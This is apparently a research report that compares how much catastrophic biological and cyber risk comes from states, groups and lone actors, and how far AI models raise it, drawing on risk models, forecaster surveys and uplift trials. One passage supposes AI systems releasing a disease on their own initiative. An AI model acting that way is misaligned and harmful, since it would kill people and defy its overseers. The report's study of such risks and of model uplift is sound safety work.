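If the argument is right, the extra danger would come mainly from accidents. A government that builds a programme out of fear may not want to use it and may be perfectly deterrable. But if four more governments built programmes, the eight in the example above would become twelve, and the annual risk of an accidental epidemic would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

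### Agents of Doom

Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, calls powerful institutions such as militaries and large companies "Agents of Doom" because they create most catastrophic risk, though they don't want a catastrophe. Torres had earlier asked who would press a doomsday button. In 2023, Torres took up Kemp's idea and asked who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened, which could be whoever built the button. Torres recommends using both approaches, because a dangerous person needs a weapon and an institution may supply it.

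The Soviet programme fits Kemp's description. Its managers competed for money and status, its scientists had careers to protect, and its generals wanted to match an enemy programme that no longer existed. They could all make the end of civilisation more likely without wanting it. Paxton also lists prestige and bureaucratic autonomy among the reasons a state might seek biological weapons, and neither has much to do with winning a war.

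Responsibility and probability are different measures, though. If a laboratory employee stole a weapon and started an epidemic, the employee would be the attacker, but the government that made the weapon would share the blame. Counting the deaths under both lone actors and states would exaggerate the total, so any estimate of states' share of the risk has to specify where such cases belong. The distinction matters less for prevention, because the employee could not have stolen the weapon if the government had never made it.

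## How the size of the harm depends on the weapon

An employee who steals a contagious agent from a state laboratory might kill as many people as the state could have, because the disease would spread without further help. With stolen explosives, the damage is limited by the amount taken. Much of the disagreement about who poses the greatest risk depends on which of these two kinds of weapon people have in mind.

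### Resource-bound and self-spreading weapons

The harm from a resource-bound weapon grows with the resources the attacker puts into it. This is true of most conventional attacks and of chemical weapons, which harm only the people they reach. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway injured thousands of people but killed fewer than 20, despite the sect's money and trained chemists. A nuclear bomb is far more destructive, but only states have built one, and destroying more cities takes more bombs. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 partly escaped this limit by using aircraft that other people had built and fuelled.

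An attacker's resources matter much less once a self-spreading weapon, such as a contagious pathogen, is loose. If each infected person infects two others, an outbreak that starts with a thousand times as many cases as another is only about ten rounds of infection ahead of it, because ten doublings multiply the number of new cases by 1,024. The final toll depends mainly on the disease and on how people respond to it.

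Japan's attacks on Chinese towns are close to a natural experiment, because the same attacker used similar means each time. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports an average of 330 casualties per attack. But one attack started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, about 90 times that average.

In the earlier three-step example, strong actors cause most of the deaths if each of their successes kills 20 times as many people as a weak actor's, as might happen with a weapon whose harm is limited by the attacker's resources. If the weapon spreads by itself and every success does equal harm, weak actors cause 93 per cent of the deaths.

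The assumption that strong and weak actors would cause equal harm is a simplification, because a strong actor may have a more dangerous agent. If Montague is right about the hardest step, only strong actors could ever have the most dangerous agents. Nuclear weapons make the distinction between strong and weak actors less clear, because a single explosion could provoke a war between states, and most of the deaths would then come from weapons the original attacker never had.

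### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large events account for much of the total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a power law to describe how deaths vary between attacks. Among attacks that kill anyone, the chance of killing at least x people is

P(deaths ≥ x) = x^(−a)

For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the exponent a is 0.5, a value taken from earlier research. At that value, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. For wars the exponent is 0.41, so likelihood falls slightly more slowly as deaths rise.

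Attacks that kill ten times as many people are only a third as frequent, so each step up in size adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one below it. The table below uses the terrorism figure and assumes no attack can kill more than a million people.

| Deaths in the attack | Share of attacks | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 68% | 0.2% |
| 10 to 100 | 22% | 0.7% |
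| 100 to 1,000 | 7% | 2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2% | 7% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.7% | 22% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.2% | 68% |

With this exponent, the average number of deaths per attack is the square root of the largest possible number. Suppose one class of actor makes 100 fatal attacks a year, none of which can kill more than 1,000 people, and another makes one attack a year that could kill up to a billion. The first class would cause about 3,200 expected deaths a year and the second about 32,000. Whichever class can carry out the deadliest attacks therefore accounts for most of the expected deaths, even if it seldom attacks.

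This result holds only if the exponent is below 1. If it were exactly 1, every row of the table would contribute equally to the total deaths, and if it were above 1, small attacks would cause most of them. History is broadly consistent with a low exponent. The attacks of 11 September account for the vast majority of American deaths from terrorism, and wars between great powers account for most deaths in war.

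### Extending the curve to extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie then extend the curve to attacks that kill more than five billion people, which would be about 14 in a million attacks. Assuming one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that an attack that deadly leads to extinction, they put the annual extinction risk from terrorism at 1.4 in a million. For war, they assume that a new one begins every two years and that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the wars on this scale. This gives an annual extinction risk of 0.5 in a million, so terrorists appear nearly three times as dangerous as states at war.

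That ranking depends on a questionable attack rate. The curve describes attacks that kill at least one person, but the rate of one a year comes from lists that include hoaxes, threats and attacks without casualties. Only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents on those lists killed anyone. If all 42 had followed the curve, about 13 would have killed ten or more people, but none did. Counting only fatal incidents, including one among the 24 biological crimes listed separately, lowers the rate to about one every 20 years. The terrorism estimate then falls to 0.07 in a million, a seventh of the estimate for war.

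There are other reasons to distrust the extrapolation, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call "naive". Their example of a large attack is Aum's, which caused more than 1,000 casualties, but almost all of those people survived, and the extrapolation is about deaths. It also extends the curve to events more than a million times larger than Aum's attack. The slope is based partly on chemical attacks, which cannot grow as an epidemic does, so there is little reason to expect the same slope to continue. And the curve pools all attackers, so it cannot show whether the people who carry out small attacks could ever carry out enormous ones.

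Risk estimates based on historical data could also be too low, because the data leave out the possibility that technology will give advanced weapons to many more people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider this possibility the primary source of future risk.

Their two other models give very different estimates. One uses an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median respondent gave a 2 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, or roughly 200 in a million per year. The other starts from an assessment of accidents in research on potential pandemic diseases. It doubles the risk to allow for deliberate misuse, scales it up to the whole world, and assumes that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would threaten humanity's survival. This gives between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million per year. They admit that the 1 in 10,000 figure is somewhat arbitrary.

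The three models thus span about four orders of magnitude. The more modest claim, that the largest attacks an actor can carry out account for most of the expected deaths, requires only that the exponent be low over that range. Even this claim is better supported for war, where the data cover 97 conflicts, than for biological terrorism.

### Cybercrime has a thinner tail

Most losses from cyberattacks come from small, common events. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals lose about $200 billion, attacks and their aftermath cost businesses about as much, and prevention costs another $100 billion. Even on conservative estimates, the annual total is about ten times the cost of the most expensive single incident.

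Anterola and colleagues use the expected-harm formula to divide this $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. One kind from each of their five tiers of attacker appears below, from least to most skilled.

| Type of attack | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Total loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 billion |
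| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion |
| Compromise of a software supplier | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12 billion |

From the first row to the last, the loss per success rises by a factor of one million, while the number of attempts falls by a factor of nearly seven million. This roughly matches a power law with an exponent of 1.1, just above the value at which small events begin to dominate. Across all ten kinds of attack, the two least skilled tiers cause $260 billion of the losses, compared with $90 billion for the two most skilled.

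The gap is much wider for the harm that AI adds. Of the $68 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues attribute to public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, only about $0.25 billion comes from the top two tiers. They assume that AI would draw less skilled people into elite attacks and that most of these newcomers would fail.

The dominance of the low tiers is again an assumption, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs to make the rows add up to $500 billion. The last row also looks too high. It implies slightly more than one successful $10 billion attack every year, but the costliest cyberattack on record probably did about that much damage, and it happened once. However, the $500 billion excludes the value of stolen intellectual property and harm to national security, which are the main purposes of state espionage. Low-skilled criminals may well cause the largest financial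 losses, with states causing more of the harm that nobody has estimated in dollars.

In the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled in 2025, amateurs also gained the most from the AI of that time, through phishing. Their model of state espionage shows a fall in risk, but this is partly an artefact of using language models in place of experts. The language models tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very large losses from the average. In the one scenario where human experts also gave estimates, a ransomware attack on a small company, the humans expected much larger increases in risk and a heavier tail than the language models did.

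In two of the scenarios, a state-level attacker prepares to cut off electricity during a crisis but limits the damage to avoid full-scale retaliation. A state's most harmful attack may therefore do much less damage than the state is capable of, which is another reason extreme harm is rare in peacetime. Extreme harm may be becoming more likely, however. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on controlling exports of advanced AI, cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses quadrupled in size between 2017 and 2024.

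### NotPetya

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, so it has more in common with a contagious disease than with phishing. In June 2017 Russia attacked Ukraine with a worm called NotPetya. Its designers tried to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it spread around the world and cost about $10 billion, according to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026). WannaCry, released a month earlier, cost about $1 billion, and would have cost more if an accidental off switch in its code had not stopped the attack after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think the worst versions of either attack could have cost about $100 billion.

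NotPetya shows that a state's restraint does not always limit the harm it does. Russia's leaders could choose whom to attack, but they could not control where the worm spread afterwards. The case also resembles a theft from a weapons laboratory. Like WannaCry, NotPetya relied on hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti consider such tools by far the hardest part of making a destructive worm, and the leak made them available to everyone at once.

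Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers. Worms can still spread by themselves, but better security has made the risk chain harder to complete and put such attacks beyond most individuals. States have carried out the recent major attacks.

Halstead and Righetti estimate how AI might reverse this. For each class of attacker, they multiply capability, willingness and damage, using the same damage figure for every class, as the self-spreading principle implies. They estimate that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers and 15 to 55 states with strong cyber forces. If AI enabled a quarter of those hackers to develop the necessary tools, at least 2,500 people would gain an ability that mainly states have now.

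In that scenario, the model estimates that expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, assuming AI does nothing to help defenders. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed a small group of security experts and forecasters, whose median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. They disagreed considerably about how willing states would be to release a worm, so the survey is weak evidence about which class of actor would be responsible.

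Other destructive cyberattacks require large resources. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, could copy itself, but building it required detailed knowledge of one plant. A former head of the CIA put the cost of the whole operation at $1 billion to $2 billion, and it may have delayed Iran's programme by only several months. Power grids are also difficult targets. In a July 2026 report in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe defines a catastrophic attack on the American grid as a blackout affecting about 100 million people for a week. That would be 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

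The table below gives the class that each type of weapon favours, meaning the class likely to cause most of the harm from it.

| Weapon | Class it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional and chemical weapons | States, then capable groups | Killing more people takes more material and more attackers |
| Nuclear weapons | States | Only states have made them, and each further city takes another bomb |
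| Contagious biological weapons | Skilled insiders, capable groups and states while the work is hard; novices if it becomes easy | One success can spread equally far whoever achieves it, so the number of successes decides |
| Phishing and online fraud | Lone actors with little skill | Small losses add up over millions of attempts |
| Sabotage of power grids and industrial plants | States | Each target needs its own costly preparation |
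| Destructive computer worms | States now; lone actors if AI supplies the tools | The damage spreads by itself, but few attackers can build the worm |

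## Estimates of expected harm for each class

If a contagious weapon does the same harm whoever releases it, the class with the most successful attackers poses the greatest risk. Righetti tried to count successful attackers, but only counted lone actors. Other forecasters have compared states with non-state actors in much less detail, and their rankings contradict one another.

### Righetti's model

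Righetti multiplies six numbers to get the expected deaths per year from epidemics started by lone actors. The table gives a central value for each number, with a 90 per cent range in brackets.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
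| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance that an attack starts an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

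Righetti estimated the number of people by starting from American degree statistics, leaving out those who could not afford the equipment, and scaling the result up to the world. Biologists who trained long ago count for less in the estimate because laboratory techniques have changed.

The laboratory figures depend on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that the number still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so about 8 per cent of those who work for a month continue for a year. The surveyed specialists thought a science graduate was far more likely to succeed after a year than after three months, but few would last a year, so the overall chance of success is only about 1 per cent. People who work for at least a year account for 63 per cent of the successes. To raise the overall chance much, AI would have to help the majority who give up within a few months.

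Righetti's summary table mislabels the figures in the third row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses them as the share who succeed. Reading the label literally would cut the biologists' share of the risk by more than half. The value for novices is also inconsistent, at 26 per cent in the detailed tables, 33 per cent in the summary and 50 per cent in the text. Using 26 per cent comes closest to reproducing the published results.

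The 20 per cent chance of an epidemic combines three guesses. Righetti gives a 40 per cent chance that any known agent within such attackers' reach could cause an epidemic, a 50 per cent chance that the attacker chooses one that can, and an 80 per cent chance that it then spreads. The product is 16 per cent, which Righetti rounds up. The first guess reflects uncertainty about a biological fact that is the same for every attacker. If no suitable agent exists, they will all fail. If one does, each attack has about a 40 per cent chance of starting an epidemic (50 per cent times 80 per cent), so one success would be a strong warning of others.

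Righetti estimated the death toll from records of natural epidemics. Most of the averages Righetti considered fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they depend heavily on the largest epidemics. Leaving out those that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

### Results with and without AI

Righetti's main AI scenario assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds. The first is that, in a controlled trial, the share of science graduates who can complete a difficult virology task within three months is ten percentage points higher with access to AI. The second is that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

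Righetti then raises the laboratory success rate from 1 to 11 per cent for science graduates, from 0.1 to 1 per cent for everyone else and from 20 to 40 per cent for biologists. The rate of attempts doubles among novices and stays the same among biologists. The share who overcome practical obstacles does not change, because Righetti assumes that less capable people reaching that stage would offset the gains from better planning. In a more severe scenario, AI also crosses a third threshold by helping to identify an agent that could cause an outbreak comparable to Covid-19. The chance of an epidemic then rises to 30 per cent and the average toll to 10 million.

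| | Without AI | Two thresholds crossed | Three thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 1.3% (0.17–14.6%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 52,000 (4,000–985,000) |

If two thresholds are crossed, the number of people able to attack rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the people who gain the ability are novices, who are less likely to try. All of these figures assume no new safeguards.

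The ranges with and without AI overlap, but that does not mean AI might make no difference, because both calculations share most of their uncertain inputs. For example, if mass-casualty intent is rarer than Righetti thinks, both results are too high, but the ratio between them hardly changes.

The effects of ability and intent also multiply. If the science graduates' laboratory success rate rose to 10 per cent and nothing else changed, the total would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If instead their rate of attempts rose to one per million, the total would stay below 33,000. If both rose, it would exceed 100,000.

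The published death tolls are medians of simulated results, which understate expected harm when a few results are extremely high. Multiplying the central values gives about 4,000 deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with two thresholds crossed, twice the published figures. If the simulated totals follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, Righetti's ranges imply averages roughly four times the medians.

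Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model, entered their own values, and then gave overall estimates that could differ from the model's result. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent if AI crossed two thresholds. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, with a 90 per cent range of 550 to 250,000 in the AI scenario.

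These medians are close to Righetti's, but individual reviewers disagreed so much that some of their 90 per cent ranges for the same input did not overlap. The reviewers had also read a draft explaining Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the similar medians are a useful check for obvious mistakes but not independent confirmation.

### Skilled insiders against novices

Righetti does not publish each group's share of the risk, but multiplying the central values gives a rough estimate. The biologists roughly correspond to skilled insiders, although some may no longer have laboratory access. The other two groups are novices.

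| | Share of attempts without AI | Share of risk without AI | Share of risk with AI | Share of risk with AI if novices' intent does not rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 2% | 74% | 21% | 35% |
| Science graduates | 23% | 19% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 76% | 6% | 18% | 15% |

Without AI, biologists make one attempt in 50 but cause about three quarters of the risk. With two thresholds crossed, their share of the risk falls to about a fifth, or a third if easier attacks do not lead more novices to try. The risk from biologists still doubles, but the risk from novices grows so much faster that novices account for almost 90 per cent of the increase due to AI.

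If nothing else changed, science graduates would match biologists in expected harm once the graduates' laboratory success rate reached 3.9 per cent. Righetti's range for the present rate goes up to 4 per cent, so the two groups might be about equal even without AI.

The biologists' lead depends most on the assumption that they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try. If the two groups were equally likely to try, the biologists' share without AI would fall from 74 to 22 per cent. Four reviewers argued that people with technical training are less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

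Righetti's assumption that every successful attack does equal harm may understate the biologists' share of expected deaths. Several reviewers expected a trained biologist to cause more deaths than a novice, and one suggested 100 to 1,000 times as many. If a biologist's attack caused even ten times as many deaths, biologists would account for 97 per cent of expected deaths without AI and 73 per cent with it. With AI, biologists could therefore cause most of the deaths even if novices started most of the epidemics.

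### Estimates that include states

In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an author posting as ASB attributes about 80 per cent of the risk (range 65–95) to non-state attackers, 15 per cent (5–25) to states and 5 per cent (1–10) to accidents by civilian scientists. The estimate covers only catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity. It excludes attacks by AI systems acting on their own initiative, which ASB thinks might outweigh everything else.

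ASB considers a government about as likely to deliberately release such a weapon as to deliberately use nuclear weapons. It therefore attributes more than 80 per cent of the state share to accidental or unauthorised releases, and less than 3 per cent of the total to deliberate attacks by states. It gives civilian accidents a small share because scientists who study dangerous diseases mostly imitate what nature might produce, whereas an attacker would try to combine many harmful traits. ASB admits that the breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics".

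Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave almost the reverse ranking. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that they expected 0.15 biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people each by states by 2050, and 0.038 by non-state actors. By that estimate, states would carry out about 80 per cent of such attacks. The superforecasters expected one attack killing more than 1,000 people by each kind of actor.

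The tournament's 14 specialists in biological risk expected two non-state attacks and 1.4 state attacks killing more than 1,000 people, but their median forecast for attacks killing more than 100,000 was zero for both. That zero is hard to reconcile with the 3 per cent chance they gave of an engineered disease killing at least a tenth of humanity this century. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two answers, or may have been thinking of other causes, such as an AI system releasing a disease. Eight of the 14 were graduate students, and Williams warns against treating the group as representative of the field.

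| Estimate | Threshold | Share from non-state actors | Share from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | More than 1,000 deaths | 59% | 41% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than 1,000 deaths | 50% | 50% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | More than 100,000 deaths | 20% | 80% |
| ASB | A substantial fraction of humanity | 80% | 15%, mostly accidental or unauthorised |

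None of these estimates separates lone actors from capable groups. Montague considers capable groups the main danger but does not estimate their share of the risk.

### Forecasts of the total risk

More recent surveys estimate the total risk without dividing it among classes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, which also supplied some of Righetti's evidence on intent and laboratory success. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 was 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

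The specialists surveyed also estimated the annual risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to complete a difficult laboratory task. Their median estimate was 1.25 per cent. Righetti's inputs would give 1.6 per cent from science graduates alone, or 3.1 per cent if their rate of attempts doubled. The typical specialist apparently expected fewer of these graduates to try, or more of them to fail for other reasons. The specialists' estimate fell to 0.4 per cent with strong safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

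The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a broader survey from May and June 2026, suggests that deliberate misuse may not be the most likely source of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They mentioned people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often, at about the same rate as transport accidents.

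The same survey is relevant to low-skilled cybercriminals because it asked experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with deception and fraud as a major cause of the increase. These forecasts cover reported losses from all kinds of criminals, so we cannot tell from them how much the least skilled would contribute.

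The median expert surveyed gave a 2 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid. The survey included no question about who would be responsible.

### Why the rankings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how forecasters classify events. ASB counts an unauthorised release from a state laboratory as a state risk, even if the culprit was a skilled insider. Reclassifying all such releases could lower states' share by up to 15 percentage points, though most of the releases it covers may be accidents.

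The estimated share of risk from states also varies with the death-toll threshold. The superforecasters gave states a larger share of the attacks that kill more than 100,000 people than of those that kill more than 1,000. ASB considers much larger catastrophes and gives states a small share. Both could be right, because a government might kill 100,000 people in an enemy country and expect to survive, but it would have little reason to kill a large part of humanity. States' share could therefore rise with the death toll up to a point and then fall. The evidence for this pattern is weak, however, because the estimates come from different people who may disagree.

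ASB's ranking would not hold for every smaller disaster. For catastrophes that do not threaten humanity's existence, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* puts more probability on natural pandemics and slightly more on threats to agriculture.

The forecasts also cover different periods. Righetti's baseline is for attackers without new help from AI, while the attackers in ASB's estimate probably have a great deal of it. The superforecasters looked ahead to 2050, but they answered before the release of ChatGPT. Over the 28 years from 2022, Righetti's baseline of 0.15 per cent a year would produce about 0.04 epidemics. This is almost exactly what the superforecasters expected from non-state actors, although Righetti includes smaller epidemics and leaves out organised groups. If AI had been past Righetti's two thresholds for the whole period, the expected number of epidemics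 caused by lone actors would be about 0.29, nearly twice the number of attacks the superforecasters expected from states. A change in AI's abilities could therefore move lone actors above states in the ranking, even if the risk from states did not fall.

The choice of historical evidence also affects the ranking. Most tournament forecasters based their estimates on past attacks. Japan's attacks on China gave them a precedent for states, but they had no successful non-state attack on a similar scale. Kaufman and ASB think better technology will bring in more attackers. Anyone who agrees will give such records little weight and expect non-state attacks to become much more common. Righetti takes a middle position, since the AI scenario only doubles the rate at which novices attempt attacks.

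### Lone actors against groups and states

Righetti's model compares different kinds of lone actors but leaves out capable groups and states, so we cannot tell from its results whether lone actors are more dangerous than either. Righetti says the estimate is probably a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

The 2025 survey put the annual risk from all human causes at 0.3 per cent, and Righetti puts the risk from lone actors at 0.15 per cent. Subtracting one from the other does not give a reliable estimate of the risk from groups, states and accidents, because the two figures come from different people and methods. Righetti's 90 per cent range is also wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent, so the risk from lone actors could be less than a tenth of the survey's total or several times larger than it.

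Some published figures measure different quantities. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) calculated 500 expected deaths per attempt without a chatbot and 1,700 with one. The scenario was invented. Walsh treated participants' scores on a planning exercise as chances of success and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. Comparing these results with Righetti's figure of 2,000 deaths a year would require the number of attempts per year, which Walsh did not estimate.

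If eight governments have biological weapons programmes, each would need only a one in 5,000 chance per year of causing an epidemic for their combined risk to roughly equal Righetti's baseline for lone actors. If two AI thresholds were crossed and the state programmes did not change, each would need a chance of about one in 760 to match the higher risk from lone actors. Nobody outside the programmes knows enough about their work and safety to say whether the real chance is above or below either figure.

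The estimate for capable groups also depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. Suppose a capable group seriously tries to cause an epidemic once every 50 years, roughly the rate implied by the single strong case since 1970, Aum Shinrikyo. In a 2024 assessment that Righetti cites, twelve experts gave a "somewhat capable group" a 40 to 50 per cent chance of success. With Righetti's 20 per cent chance that an attack starts an epidemic, the risk from groups is about 0.18 per cent a year, slightly more than the baseline for all lone actors. But one case is very weak evidence for a rate, and Aum failed at easier biological work. If the chance of success were 5 per cent, the risk would fall to 0.02 per cent a year, and capable groups would rank far below lone actors.

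## Whether AI has yet made any class more dangerous

Righetti's estimates for a world with AI assume that AI has crossed certain thresholds of usefulness. Sceptics doubt that any model has done so, and if they are right, the lower estimates for a world without AI still apply. The evidence comes mainly from experiments with volunteers and from what AI companies publish about their own models and users.

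### Four sceptical claims

People who doubt that AI has raised the risk may mean any of four things:

- AI gives attackers no uplift, because it only repeats what they could find on the internet.
- AI improves plans on paper but does not help people do the laboratory work.
- AI helps people who have no wish to kill, such as working scientists, rather than those who do.
- AI helps with ordinary crime and conventional attacks more than with catastrophic ones.

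Only the claim that AI provides no uplift implies that AI has made nobody more dangerous. The claim about laboratory work matters much more for novices than for skilled insiders, who already have the practical skill that novices lack. If AI helped only people who would never attack, it would not increase expected harm. If AI mainly helps with ordinary attacks, it has made some people more dangerous without making them a catastrophic threat.

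### The early studies

Most of the evidence published by 2024 suggested that AI had not made attackers more capable. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In the earliest, from 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that AI would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group that used only the internet.

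The research organisation RAND randomly assigned 45 people, working in teams, to plan an attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not score significantly higher. OpenAI then tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and also found no statistically significant effect. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but gave few details.

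Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but did not rule out danger from future models. They also pointed out that information is only an early part of the risk chain, and that no study had linked better information to success at the later steps.

A small study can easily miss a real effect. In OpenAI's study, average accuracy scores rose with AI by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. These gains could have been due to chance or early signs that AI helps experts more than novices.

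### Novices on paper

AI does provide uplift for work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied 57 people who were new to biology, of whom 47 had a technical background and could program and ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, on eight sets of questions and tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the AI models scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the result may mostly reflect what the models know, and some novices evidently made the answers worse.

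Planning an attack requires more than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest planning studies so far, conducted for Amazon. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and about 140 of them worked on biology. These participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Their scenario was a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

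Some participants wrote a plan using only the internet, and others used an unreleased AI model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

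Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The expert panels' lowest average ratings gave the AI-assisted biological plans a 7 per cent chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties. The standard is strict, since a model that helped people write plans but not revise them would fail it. Even so, plans with these ratings fall far short of the "satisfactory" plans that Righetti's second threshold requires.

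The radiological result contradicts the claim that AI gives no uplift, but it is consistent with the claim that AI helps mainly with smaller attacks, because a radiological weapon is resource-bound. Before release, Amazon trained the model to refuse such help and improved its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

A more recent trial adds little. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes giving a few novices five hours to plan a laboratory project with either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. But the trial was small and compared the models only with each other, so it cannot rule out that they help novices more than a search engine does.

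### Novices in the laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 novices had access to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. They had to complete five tasks that modelled making a virus, with harmless materials and no human help. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer.

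Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The specialists and forecasters whom the team had surveyed expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

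Other measures were more favourable to AI. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step than participants without AI. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

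Righetti's first threshold is a gain of ten percentage points within three months. A standard calculation from the numbers who completed the trial's core tasks gives a 95 per cent range for AI's effect from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not crossed the threshold, although Righetti's task and time limit differ from the trial's. But a gain of 7 points would have doubled the novices' success rate, and hence their expected harm. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

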